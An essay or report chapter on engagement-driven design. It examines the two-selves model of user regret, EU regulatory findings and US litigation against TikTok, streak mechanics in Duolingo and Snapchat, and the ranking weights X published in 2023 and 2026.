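*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Raghavan, 2022) summarises a model by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that starts from the familiar experience of doing something online and regretting it afterwards. The model gives each user two selves, an impulsive System 1 that usually decides whether to keep watching and a reflective System 2 that stands for the user's long-term values.

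Three properties of the content determine how a session goes. *Value* is what the reflective self gets from each item. *Span*, which the model treats as random, is how long the content keeps giving the reflective self any value. *Moreishness* is the content's pull on the impulsive self. Someone with consistent preferences would leave when the span ran out, but the user in the model stays as long as the impulsive self likes what it sees, and gives up whatever else she could have done with the time.

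The effect is easiest to see in a simplified example with invented numbers. One unit is the value of what the user would otherwise have done during one video. Her net benefit is then the value per video times the number of videos within the span, minus the total number she watches.

| Content | Value per video | Videos within span | Watched after that | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
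| Celebrity clips, mildly moreish | 3 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| Celebrity clips, very moreish | 3 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Short science series | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| Long science series | 3 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 36 − 14 = 22 |
| One clear tutorial | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Five confusing tutorials | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

With the celebrity clips, the user watches more than three times as much and ends up worse off than if she had never opened the app. With the science series, both her viewing and her benefit more than double. Raghavan also describes the subtler case of the tutorials, where the impulsive self plays no part. Her viewing still rises and her benefit falls, because she needs five bad explanations to learn what one good one would have taught her. A feed tuned to viewing time would choose the second row of each pair, which is better for her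 only in the case of the science series.

Raghavan calls the first kind of content "junk food" and content like the science series "salad". The authors prove that under certain conditions on the available content, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result they could have. But a platform that has only the "total watched" column can't tell which kind it is serving. It needs other evidence, such as surveys or how often people come back. It can also switch autoplay off for a while. If people then watch much less of some type of video, that type is probably moreish.

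The model counts only the reflective self's gains as benefits, but someone who regrets an evening of silly videos may be too hard on herself. The model also doesn't establish that TikTok is mostly junk food, which would take evidence about its videos and the people who watch them.

### February: scrolling on autopilot

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as features of that design. The Commission said these features constantly "reward" users with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". This mode roughly corresponds to system 1.

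The Commission faulted TikTok's risk assessment for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding, as it later did with Meta's. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. It based these conclusions on TikTok's reports, internal data and answers to its questions, and on published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction.

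Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that TikTok is "by far" the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU use most after midnight, and that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend between four and five hours a day on it (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*). These figures measure use, so we can't tell from them alone whether autoplay keeps teenagers awake or whether they are awake anyway and like TikTok best.

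TikTok rejected the findings, with a spokesperson telling Gizmodo that they "present a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and that the company would challenge them through every means available. The statement doesn't address the night-time use or the dismissible tools. Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, made a more pointed objection, telling Daher that the Commission was in effect asking TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. One reply, based on the two-selves model, is that an app can be attractive because it has high value or because it is very moreish, and the Commission objects to the second. But Taelman is right that it is hard to remove one and leave the other.

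As with Meta, the Commission could impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance (Tamsut, 2026, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*).

### November: the case against viewing time

The second design finding came on 6 November, after one in July about protections for minors. It concerned what the feed recommends, rather than scrolling or notifications. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of that type the feed shows her, which can harm her when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole". Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and one said the investigation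 was "addressing a business model".

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Investigators spent two and a half years developing their tools. They studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from experts in mental health and system design, and also obtained data and documents from inside TikTok. They did not use the exact algorithm, and one official said they had enough information without it. That is plausible, because anyone who watched a few hundred recommendations in the toy feed above could see the narrowing without learning the update rule. The officials kept their specific tests secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which also means outside researchers can't repeat them.

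Investigators chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's own rules, which one official called the "least harmful" category. They included "what I eat in a day" videos and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin. One such video may be harmless, but officials argued that hundreds or thousands in a row damage people's mental well-being, especially that of young and vulnerable users. This choice kept the case from being about censorship, because the remedy is to space the videos out rather than delete them. It also focused the case on harm that ordinary moderation can't address, since moderators judge videos one at a time.

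The Commission's case depends partly on what the videos are about. A run of 500 recipe videos is as repetitive as a run of 500 about loneliness, but the Commission doesn't object to the recipes. Someone has to decide which themes become harmful when repeated, and here the Commission did so with clinicians' help. Their advice is a better basis than an engineer's guess, but the decision is still a judgment about what is good for people.

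The Commission concluded that TikTok's tools for breaking up such runs don't work. It found that "dispersion", TikTok's technique for diversifying the feed, is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while.

TikTok's own 2025 risk report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, gives some support to this criticism. In it, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of permitted videos may affect their well-being. TikTok rates the risk from a broad category of online engagement, including extended use and social comparison, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous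 challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok has no reason to remove, so, as Isola points out, the removal figures don't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates, and it measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the controls change anything.

The Commission's main demand is that TikTok base its recommendations on users' explicit preferences instead of on how long they watch. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants controls that users can find more easily. In July, the Commission told Meta to make its feeds less engagement-oriented but, unlike in TikTok's case, did not say what should replace engagement.

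The model supports the proposal, because a question gives the reflective self a chance to answer. But few people touch their settings, so TikTok would have to ask them questions, and the timing could change their answers. People would probably answer "Do you want more like this?" differently at the end of a gripping video than they would the next morning. The proposal may also fail to protect the users the Commission worries about. A girl with an eating disorder may say explicitly that she wants videos about losing weight. For her, a feed that followed explicit preferences could be as narrow as one based on watch time, and only a limit on repetition would help.

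Chan reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they "distort our platform's architecture and our commitment to user safety". TikTok added that it had a strong record of protecting its community while giving users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The claim about control can at least be tested, because the Commission has said that one of those controls loses its effect over time. TikTok can still respond to the evidence in detail before a final decision.

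### The users TikTok left without a safeguard

TikTok had run an experiment on this problem years earlier. In 2021 it changed its algorithm to break up streams of potentially harmful videos, but kept about 10 per cent of its US users, roughly 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. The public learned of this group in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a confidential 14-page review that TikTok staff had written in March 2023. The review, which a court had sealed, surfaced in litigation against social media companies.

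The staff who wrote it were looking into the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. TikTok randomly assigned him to the holdout group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. The Next Web's *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (2026) reports that Chase saw 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. About 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles that did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10 per cent broke them. The reviewers wrote that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design".

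They also recorded the reason, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026). TikTok was trying to balance safety against "the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics. Few other documents about a feed state this trade-off so openly. TikTok wanted to know how much the safeguard would reduce use, and it accepted some risk to users to find out.

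TikTok called the test routine and said it had since refined its testing. Holding a feature back from some users is standard practice, and without a control group the company couldn't have learned whether the safeguard worked. The size of the control group is harder to defend. Suppose 60 per cent of users open the app on a given day. A random group of 150,000 would measure that share with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, and a group of 15 million would reduce the error to about 0.013. TikTok therefore withheld the safeguard from a hundred times as many people to get ten times the precision. That extra precision matters mainly to a company that cares about tiny losses of daily users. Studying rare harms might have justified a very large group, but the reviewers did not give that as the test's purpose.

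The reviewers recommended a seven-day test on a group of under 1 per cent. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team, who worked there at the time but hadn't known about the test, told Bloomberg that it should have been smaller and excluded minors and suicide videos.

None of this proves that the feed caused Chase's death, or that the safeguard would have prevented it. Two of the main charges against TikTok are in tension, because if dispersion is as ineffective as the Commission found in 2026, withholding it in 2022 deprived people of less. However, the version the Commission judged may differ from the earlier one. The experiment's results could help settle how well the safeguard worked, and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal demanded them in a letter to TikTok (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). The senators also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or altered a safety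 feature because it might reduce engagement.

TikTok told Bloomberg that "our hearts break for any family that experienced a tragic loss" and that it was deeply committed to the safety and well-being of its users, especially teenagers. It said it continued to invest in detecting and removing content that violated its rules. Removing such content would have dealt with only about a tenth of what Chase saw. In written answers to Congress in May 2023, two months after the review, the company said it did not believe that using TikTok had caused any suicides, and it didn't mention the experiment. Chase's parents sued in 2023. A judge dismissed the case under Section 230, and they have appealed.

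A New York lawsuit also accuses TikTok of giving some children and teenagers safety features that did nothing while it measured their engagement and its advertising revenue. TikTok disputes this, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026).

### Alabama limits the hours, Brussels the signals

Alabama sued TikTok in 2025, arguing that its algorithm was addictive and harmed children. On 25 September 2026, three days before the trial was due to start, TikTok settled for at least $100 million. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) lists the changes for the state's teenagers. They are limited to two hours a day and cannot use the app between midnight and 6 a.m. The app must prompt a "productive pause" after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers' accounts are private by default, and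 TikTok must bar them from using cosmetic-procedure filters. The company's US joint venture said its priority had always been "fostering a safe and positive space" and that the agreement built on its commitment to protecting teens.

Huamani writes that teenagers will have the option of a non-personalised feed, whereas Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, describes an end to the customised For You page. If the non-personalised feed is only an option, most teenagers in Alabama will probably keep the feed that the state sued over.

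In terms of the two-selves model, the time limit and the pauses reduce how many videos people watch after the span has run out, but they don't affect which videos the feed picks. Two hours is still enough time for 480 fifteen-second videos, which could all be on one theme. EU officials made much the same point when they told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

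On 17 September the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act (unrelated to an American bill with the same initials), which would write its approach into law for children. The press mostly covered the age limits. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that nobody under 15 could open their own social media account, and those aged 13 and over could use only a "mini account" attached to a parent's, for an hour a day. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age limit is a very small part of the draft, which has more than 40 articles. Much of the rest sets binding rules for how social networks, video platforms, games and chatbots must design their services for children.

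One of those rules would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired it. The rule's effect depends on how "solely" is interpreted. It would change very little if platforms could comply by subtracting points for clickbait or fake accounts, as large ones already do, or by adding a survey answer to the ranking score with a weight close to zero. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, so they have time to settle how much platforms may rely on engagement.

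### A Chinese owner and a familiar objective

TikTok is hard to reconcile with the idea that feeds express the outlook of young men in San Francisco. Its parent company is Chinese, yet its staff weighed safety against daily active users, a metric that Facebook's managers also protected. The four features in the Commission's February finding are the same four it listed against Meta in July. Officials also acknowledged that other platforms lead users into rabbit holes. These similarities favour the explanation that competition for attention pushes companies towards the same objective, whoever founds or owns them.

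It is only one case, however, and not an independent one, because TikTok sells advertising in the same markets as Meta and has its American headquarters in Culver City, California. Its managers could have picked up their rivals' habits as well as their metrics. The companies also rewarded different behaviour. In 2018 Facebook gave the most weight to comments between people who knew each other, and Zuckerberg warned against passive video. TikTok built its business on people watching videos by strangers. The market may explain why both companies wanted people to come back every day, but they could still make different choices about what to encourage people to do there.

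Some of TikTok's reported choices may go beyond maximising watch time. NPR's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) describes internal documents showing that the algorithm prioritised beautiful people. Perhaps attractive faces hold viewers for longer, in which case the aim was still watch time. But if staff decided who counted as attractive, they were applying their own taste, which users elsewhere might not share.

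TikTok's employees also disagreed with one another. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes court records about a different danger, minors appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay to see. One executive wrote of fighting for months to get this fixed, against "people who didn't think the harms are severe enough".

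## Streaks, step goals and cycle tracking in habit apps

Apps that help people practise a language, walk more or follow their health reward behaviour by counting it, and most have no feed to rank. Designers choose what to count and often set a daily target, and the app displays a celebration when the user reaches it. The app doesn't reward anything the designers left out, even if it does a lot of good.

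### Why people protect a streak

The most common reward in habit apps is the streak, which resets to zero after a missed day. The marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch documented 101 apps that use streaks, including Snapchat, Wordle and the language app Duolingo, according to Scientific American. The usual explanation for their power is loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Duolingo's blog notes that a third day lengthens a two-day streak by 50 per cent, while a 201st day adds only 0.5 per cent to a 200-day streak. As the streak grows, adding a day brings less pleasure, but the learner has more to lose. Smashing Magazine's *Designing A Streak System* (2026) makes the same point about someone who has met the Apple Watch's daily movement goal for 219 days in a row and is now mostly protecting the effort already put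 in.

Some invented numbers show how this changes a decision. A tired learner would have to spend 3 units of effort on tonight's lesson, and the Spanish she would learn is worth 1 unit to her, so without a streak she skips it. Now suppose that she values each day of her streak at 0.02 units and that losses count double. Breaking a streak of *n* days then costs her:

$$2 \times 0.02 \times n = 0.04n$$

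Once her streak passes 50 days, the loss she would feel at breaking it exceeds the 2 units by which the lesson falls short, so she does the lesson. If losses counted the same as gains, her streak would have to pass 100 days. In either case, the lesson itself is worth no more to her. The streak helped her if her tiredness was an excuse she would regret in the morning, but not if she needed the sleep.

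### What Duolingo counts

Duolingo's streak originally depended on a daily goal that each learner set, perhaps 50 experience points for someone serious or 10 for someone casual. In Lenny's Newsletter's *Behind the product* (2024), Jackson Shuttleworth, who leads the company's retention team, describes replacing this requirement with one lesson a day for everyone. The number of daily users rose sharply. Under the old rule, an ambitious learner could do several lessons, miss her target and lose her streak. The new rule was more forgiving, but it rewarded her for doing a lesson each day rather than for studying as much as she had said she wanted to.

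Duolingo ran more than 600 experiments on the streak in four years and abandoned about half of the changes it tried. Several experiments involved the Streak Freeze, which preserves a streak through a missed day. The results below come from Shuttleworth and Duolingo's blog.

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| New animation when the streak grows | New learners 1.7% more likely to be using the app a week later |
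| Two Streak Freezes at a time instead of one | 0.38% more active learners each day |
| Three freezes instead of two | No further gain |
| One exercise a day instead of one lesson | No change in daily users |
| Reminder invitation reworded to mention habits, not streaks | 5% more learners accept reminders |

All of these tests measure whether people come back or agree to reminders, and none measures how much Spanish they know. Shuttleworth's answer is that the easiest way not to learn is not to return the next day. People do have to return to learn, but returning doesn't guarantee that they will. Duolingo also says that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times as likely to complete their course. We can learn little from this figure about the streak's effect, since determined people are more likely to do both.

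Duolingo does not keep every change that raises engagement. In one test, engagement rose when learners could see their points add up during a lesson. The company dropped the idea because it might distract people during lessons, a decision that came after Luis von Ahn, its co-founder and chief executive, asked where it was leading. Von Ahn reviews every experiment, so his judgment can override a metric, as it did here in favour of learning.

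A daily streak suits people with regular schedules. A nurse on rotating shifts might study for two hours on each of three days off, a total of six hours a week, and never get past a streak of three days, or five with freezes. Someone who does one three-minute lesson a day studies for only 21 minutes a week but can keep a streak for years. An evening spent speaking Spanish with neighbours doesn't count towards the streak either.

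Such gaps are either blind spots, where nobody thought of the people or behaviour the design leaves out, or trade-offs, where someone saw the drawback and accepted it. Duolingo has examples of both. One of its employees lost a "perfect" streak of about four months around the time they crossed the International Date Line, which looks like a blind spot. So does the use of a flame to represent the streak, since Duolingo's researchers found that the metaphor did not resonate in India. The supply of freezes is a trade-off. Duolingo gives two to people starting a streak, but Shuttleworth prefers to give less leeway to people with long streaks, for fear of teaching them to take days off they don't need.

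A more varied design team would probably have noticed some of the blind spots, but it could have made the same trade-offs after seeing the same retention figures.

### The same exercise with a different record

In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2022) kept the behaviour the same and changed only the record of it, to separate the effect of a streak from the commitment of the people who keep one. They ran seven studies with more than 4,000 participants and summarise them in *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* (INSEAD Knowledge).

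In one experiment, participants did three strength exercises and logged them in an app, then did a fourth. The researchers told some of them that the app had not logged the fourth, so the app showed a broken streak. Participants then chose between another strength exercise and a different type of exercise. Of those with an intact streak, 66.23 per cent chose strength again, compared with 57.86 per cent of those with a broken one. The app's record therefore changed the choice of about one person in twelve, even though they all knew they had done the fourth exercise.

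In a separate study, Silverman and Barasch found that highlighting a broken streak can discourage people. Participants answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian, and those with an intact Portuguese streak were more likely to continue when the app highlighted it. Those with a broken streak were less likely to continue when the app highlighted the break than when it showed nothing. The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for the break and weaker when they could repair it. Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping the streak becomes a goal of its own, separate from fitness or fluency. Almost half of participants would do something they disliked, such as watch an advertisement, to keep or restore a streak.

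These tasks were short, and most took place in simulated apps. They show that the display matters, but someone who loses a 300-day streak may react differently from someone whose fourth exercise was missing.

Keeping a streak can become a separate goal from learning the language. Alison Nicholson, who moved to Spain in 2018, told Charles Schwab's podcast *Choiceology* that she had finished Duolingo's whole Spanish course but kept practising because she couldn't bear to lose a streak of well over 1,000 days. She thought she would learn more by chatting to people in her village.

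### Learning or attendance

The best evidence on learning comes from *Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in Peru that randomly assigned 60,000 primary pupils to different messages about a maths platform during the summer break. For six weeks, a control group got no messages, while the other pupils got a generic weekly reminder, either alone or with a second message. For some, the second message highlighted their streak of completed weekly exercises. For others, it was a personalised reminder or congratulations. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it.

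| Messages | Used the platform at all | Weeks used, among those who did | Weeks used, across all pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Generic reminder | 6.7% | 34.2% | 2.3% |
| Personalised reminder | 9.1% | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| Streak | 8.1% | 41.1% | 3.3% |

Streak messages doubled use, but so did personalised reminders with no mention of a streak. The streak messages were better than the reminders at keeping pupils going, but worse at getting them started. There was no sign that pupils who broke a streak stayed away longer.

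On a maths test afterwards, pupils in the streak group scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations above the control group. But only 1,503 of the 60,000 pupils took the test, and those in the streak group were more likely to take it. Their gain was statistically indistinguishable from that of pupils who got the other reminders. The trial offers some evidence that streaks can help pupils learn when each one stands for a set of maths exercises, but little evidence that they work better than a well-written reminder.

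Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, counts streaks in weeks. It retired its first streak because breaks beyond a learner's control could discourage people. In the later version, described in *Introducing Streaks and Levels!*, a learner extends the streak by bringing at least one skill up to "proficient" during the week. Khan Academy considered counting a watched video or an attempted exercise but decided that neither showed meaningful learning. The weekly rule would suit the nurse with three days off. Other makers can therefore choose a different rule from Duolingo's, though Khan Academy, unlike Duolingo, has no shareholders, and no trial has compared the two rules directly.

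### Snapchat's streak takes two people

On Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, each streak is shared by two friends. It counts the consecutive days on which both have sent each other a photo or video, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Snap, Inc* (2026), a complaint that accuses the company of misleading families about addictive features. A teenager who skips a day therefore loses the streak and also lets down a friend. Users can pay to restore a streak that has ended.

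A photo of the ceiling can keep a Snapchat streak alive, but a long talk in person can't. After Babel's *Snapchat is Harming Children at an Industrial Scale* collects internal messages quoted in state lawsuits. In one from January 2017, an employee asked whether ceiling photos were behaviour the company wanted to encourage. Another wrote, "Wow, we should add more addicting features like this." In 2018, Snap's research found that over a third of users considered keeping a streak alive "extremely" or "very important". A 2019 presentation included the line "Streaks make it impossible to unplug for even a day."

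Snap told After Babel that the lawsuits present one side and may take some quotations out of context. Even so, Snap probably knew about the pressure, at least after 2019, because staff had described it in the messages, and it kept the feature. A court may not determine who made that decision. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Snap settled one addiction case before trial in November 2026.

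### Ten thousand steps

The best-known target in health tracking, 10,000 steps a day, came from the name of a Japanese pedometer, not from California or a medical study. In 1965, the company Yamasa sold the *manpo-kei*, or "10,000-step meter". Walking clubs adopted the number, and decades later Fitbit made it the default goal on its trackers.

Researchers have since tested the 10,000-step goal. A 2019 study of 16,741 older American women by I-Min Lee and colleagues found that those who took about 4,400 steps a day were 41 per cent less likely to die during the follow-up than those who took about 2,700. The benefit levelled off at about 7,500. A 2025 review by Ding and colleagues in *The Lancet Public Health* linked 7,000 steps a day to a 47 per cent lower risk of death than 2,000. These studies can't fully separate cause from effect, because illness makes people walk less. They also don't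 show that 10,000 is a bad goal, especially for younger adults, whose benefits seem to level off later.

A single threshold rewards the wrong increases in walking. Someone who goes from 3,000 steps a day to 7,000 has probably gained a lot but gets no celebration, while someone who goes from 9,500 to 10,000 gets one every day. Step counts also largely miss swimming, cycling and lifting weights. The goal suits people who walk easily and already walk a fair amount. The number looks inherited rather than based on anyone's considered view of health.

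### Periods and wheelchairs

Apple launched its Health app in 2014 as a central place for people's health data. Users could record their blood alcohol level, inhaler use and chromium intake, but not their periods. Apple added menstruation and other reproductive data in 2015, and a cycle-tracking feature with predictions in 2019.

Apple has not published an account of how it drew up the original list, so we can only infer why it left out period tracking. Lack of demand is a poor explanation, since separate period-tracking apps already existed. Privacy is not much better, since the app accepted other sensitive data, such as blood alcohol readings. The most likely explanation is that Apple overlooked it. About 70 per cent of Apple's employees were men in 2014, and there is statistical evidence that founders tend to build for people like themselves. But the workforce figure doesn't show whether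 somebody proposed period tracking and was overruled.

The Apple Watch, released in 2015, had a similar gap. It set wearers a goal of standing and moving for at least a minute in 12 different hours of the day, and it estimated their activity as if they all walked. Wheelchair users got prompts to stand, and the watch couldn't properly measure their pushes. In 2016, Apple added a wheelchair setting that counts pushes instead of steps, replaces the prompt to stand with one to roll, and offers wheelchair workouts. Apple studied wheelchair users to develop the setting and could have done so before launch, which suggests that part of the delay may have been a trade-off. The new measure still fits some people badly, such as those who use a powered chair or who walk at home and use a wheelchair outside.

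Rest days took longer to add, and until 2024 wearers could not pause their daily goals without breaking a streak, even when they were ill or injured. Users had complained about this for years, so the designers had chosen to keep the rule, even if they hadn't intended it at first.

### Whether users chose this for themselves

Defenders of habit apps can argue that people install them to change their own behaviour, a defence that doesn't apply to feeds. Barasch told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that she sees streaks as a "win-win", because people who log an activity are usually pushing themselves to accomplish something, and the company earns money when they return.

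Research on self-control supports part of this. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those who could set limits on their own future screen time cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16 per cent. People with perfect self-control would have had no use for the limits. Others were paid to cut down for a few weeks and still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

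People do want help sticking to their intentions, and a streak can provide it. But the experiment also found that participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. Someone who downloads a language app may want a push to practise without foreseeing that in three years she will be trying to preserve her streak. The experiment was about using apps less and didn't test streaks, so applying its findings to them is an extrapolation.

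The participants also set their own limits, whereas Duolingo now decides when to remind learners to practise. Learners used to choose the time themselves, but the app now sends a reminder 23 and a half hours after their last practice, because that brings more of them back. The change may well help a parent whose evenings are unpredictable, but the reminder now depends on when she last practised rather than on when she asked to receive it.

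This defence is weakest for Snapchat, whose users mostly join to talk to friends. Few can have installed it to send a photo every day. The defence is stronger for Duolingo, and one of the company's tests suggests that it can give people more say without losing users. When the app proposed a 30-day streak, adding a button to decline made learners more likely to keep coming back, while preselecting a harder goal made them less likely to. Learners can choose how long a streak to aim for, but not whether it counts days, weeks or anything they have learnt.

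## X's For You feed before and after its change of owner

Companies usually keep secret how much their feeds reward each kind of behaviour. X, formerly Twitter, is the main exception. It published part of its ranking code in 2023 and much more in 2026, and since August 2026 outsiders have been able to read the current weights. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and its workforce then shrank by about four-fifths. If a feed reflects the values of the people who run it, the effects of such a large change should be visible in X's feed.

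X's default feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts and orders them by predicted engagement. Users can switch to the Following tab, which in 2023 showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Researchers have compared For You with this chronological feed to judge what the algorithm adds.

### What Twitter published in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter put part of its recommendation code, including the ranking formula, on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before.

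In *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works*, Partridge gives the algorithm's weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted for 75, or 150 times as much as a like. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who put a plain reply at 27 reposts, twice Partridge's figure. Twitter changed the weights file soon after releasing it, so both figures may have been correct at different times.

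The formula also subtracted points for predicted negative reactions. A mute, block or request to see less of an author had a weight of −74, and a report −369. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report therefore cancelled out a 74 per cent chance of a like.

Twitter's ranking system gave a reply 13.5 points, as much as 27 likes. Facebook's 2018 scale had valued a substantial comment at 30 likes. The companies had different founders and users, so the similarity is some evidence that the business influences these weights more than the individuals who set them, although Twitter's engineers may have known what Facebook did.

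Another part of the code did reflect a decision by the new management. It multiplied the scores of posts from people who paid for Twitter Blue, the subscription Musk had relaunched, by 4 when ranking them for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the effect on a subscriber's reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the post, and that only Twitter could measure it.

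Most of the attention went to four labels in the code, which recorded whether a post's author was Musk, a "power user", a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only for statistics, such as checking whether a change to the feed had favoured one party. Musk said he hadn't known about them, and the company deleted them the same day. Labels used only for statistics don't change a post's score, and checking for partisan effects is a sensible precaution. The label for Musk is harder to explain that way, because it tracked how one man's posts were doing.

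The newsletter Platformer gave reason to suspect that engineers did more than track them. It reported in February 2023 that a Super Bowl post by President Biden drew more views than Musk's, and that engineers then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The code that Twitter released the following month contained no such multiplier. The release also lacked the trained models and the data. Musk promised to keep the published code up to date, but Social Media Today reports that the company never did.

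### How the 2026 feed picks a post

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that decides which posts and advertisements people see, and to update it every month, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The code for a largely new system appeared on GitHub on 20 January. Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, which had merged with X the year before, describes its system in *X For You Feed Algorithm*.

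When someone opens the app, the software collects their recent likes, replies and shares. Two programs then find candidate posts. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix Retrieval searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Phoenix Retrieval converts the user's history into a long list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

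The remaining posts go to the Phoenix ranking model, which xAI adapted from its chatbot, Grok. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It uses the sequence of the user's past actions to estimate how likely the user is to respond to each post in particular ways. In January it predicted 15 actions, including liking, replying, watching a video, following the author, pausing on the post, muting and reporting. The May version predicts 19, according to dicemanorama, an online guide to it. A post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are being ranked.

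The software combines these probabilities into a ranking score. It then lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and checks the highest-scoring posts for spam, violence and other problems before showing them.

Outsiders could read the January code but not run it. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, lists the missing parts, including the trained model, the code for advertisements and the service that analyses what posts contain. X's update of 15 May changed 187 files and added more than 18,000 lines to fill such gaps. The content service, called Grox, labels posts, and other parts of the system can use the labels to hold a post back. xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation for this version, lists new information about users and posts, such as the topics a user follows, whether two people follow each other, and whether a post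 is safe to place next to an advertisement.

### What people still set by hand

X's engineers wrote in January that they had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is a piece of information that a machine-learning model receives, and a hand-engineered one is something a person chose to calculate, such as how often a user has replied to an author. Phoenix instead learns from raw histories which patterns predict a reply. In this respect the change was real, because engineers no longer had to guess what makes people reply. But predicting replies more accurately doesn't determine how much a reply should count.

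X at first withheld the weights, and its January release showed the formula without them, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said such releases "give you a pretense that they're being transparent".

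That changed on 13 August 2026, when X added the working weights to its official repository. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting the technology site TechCrunch, describes a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the release also included the filters for problematic content. The weights have kept changing since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with help from the AI model Claude, gives the figures for early December.

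| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 20 between people who follow each other (any reply: 5 in August) |
| Copying the post's link | not in the formula | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −74 | −58.8 |
| Block | −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

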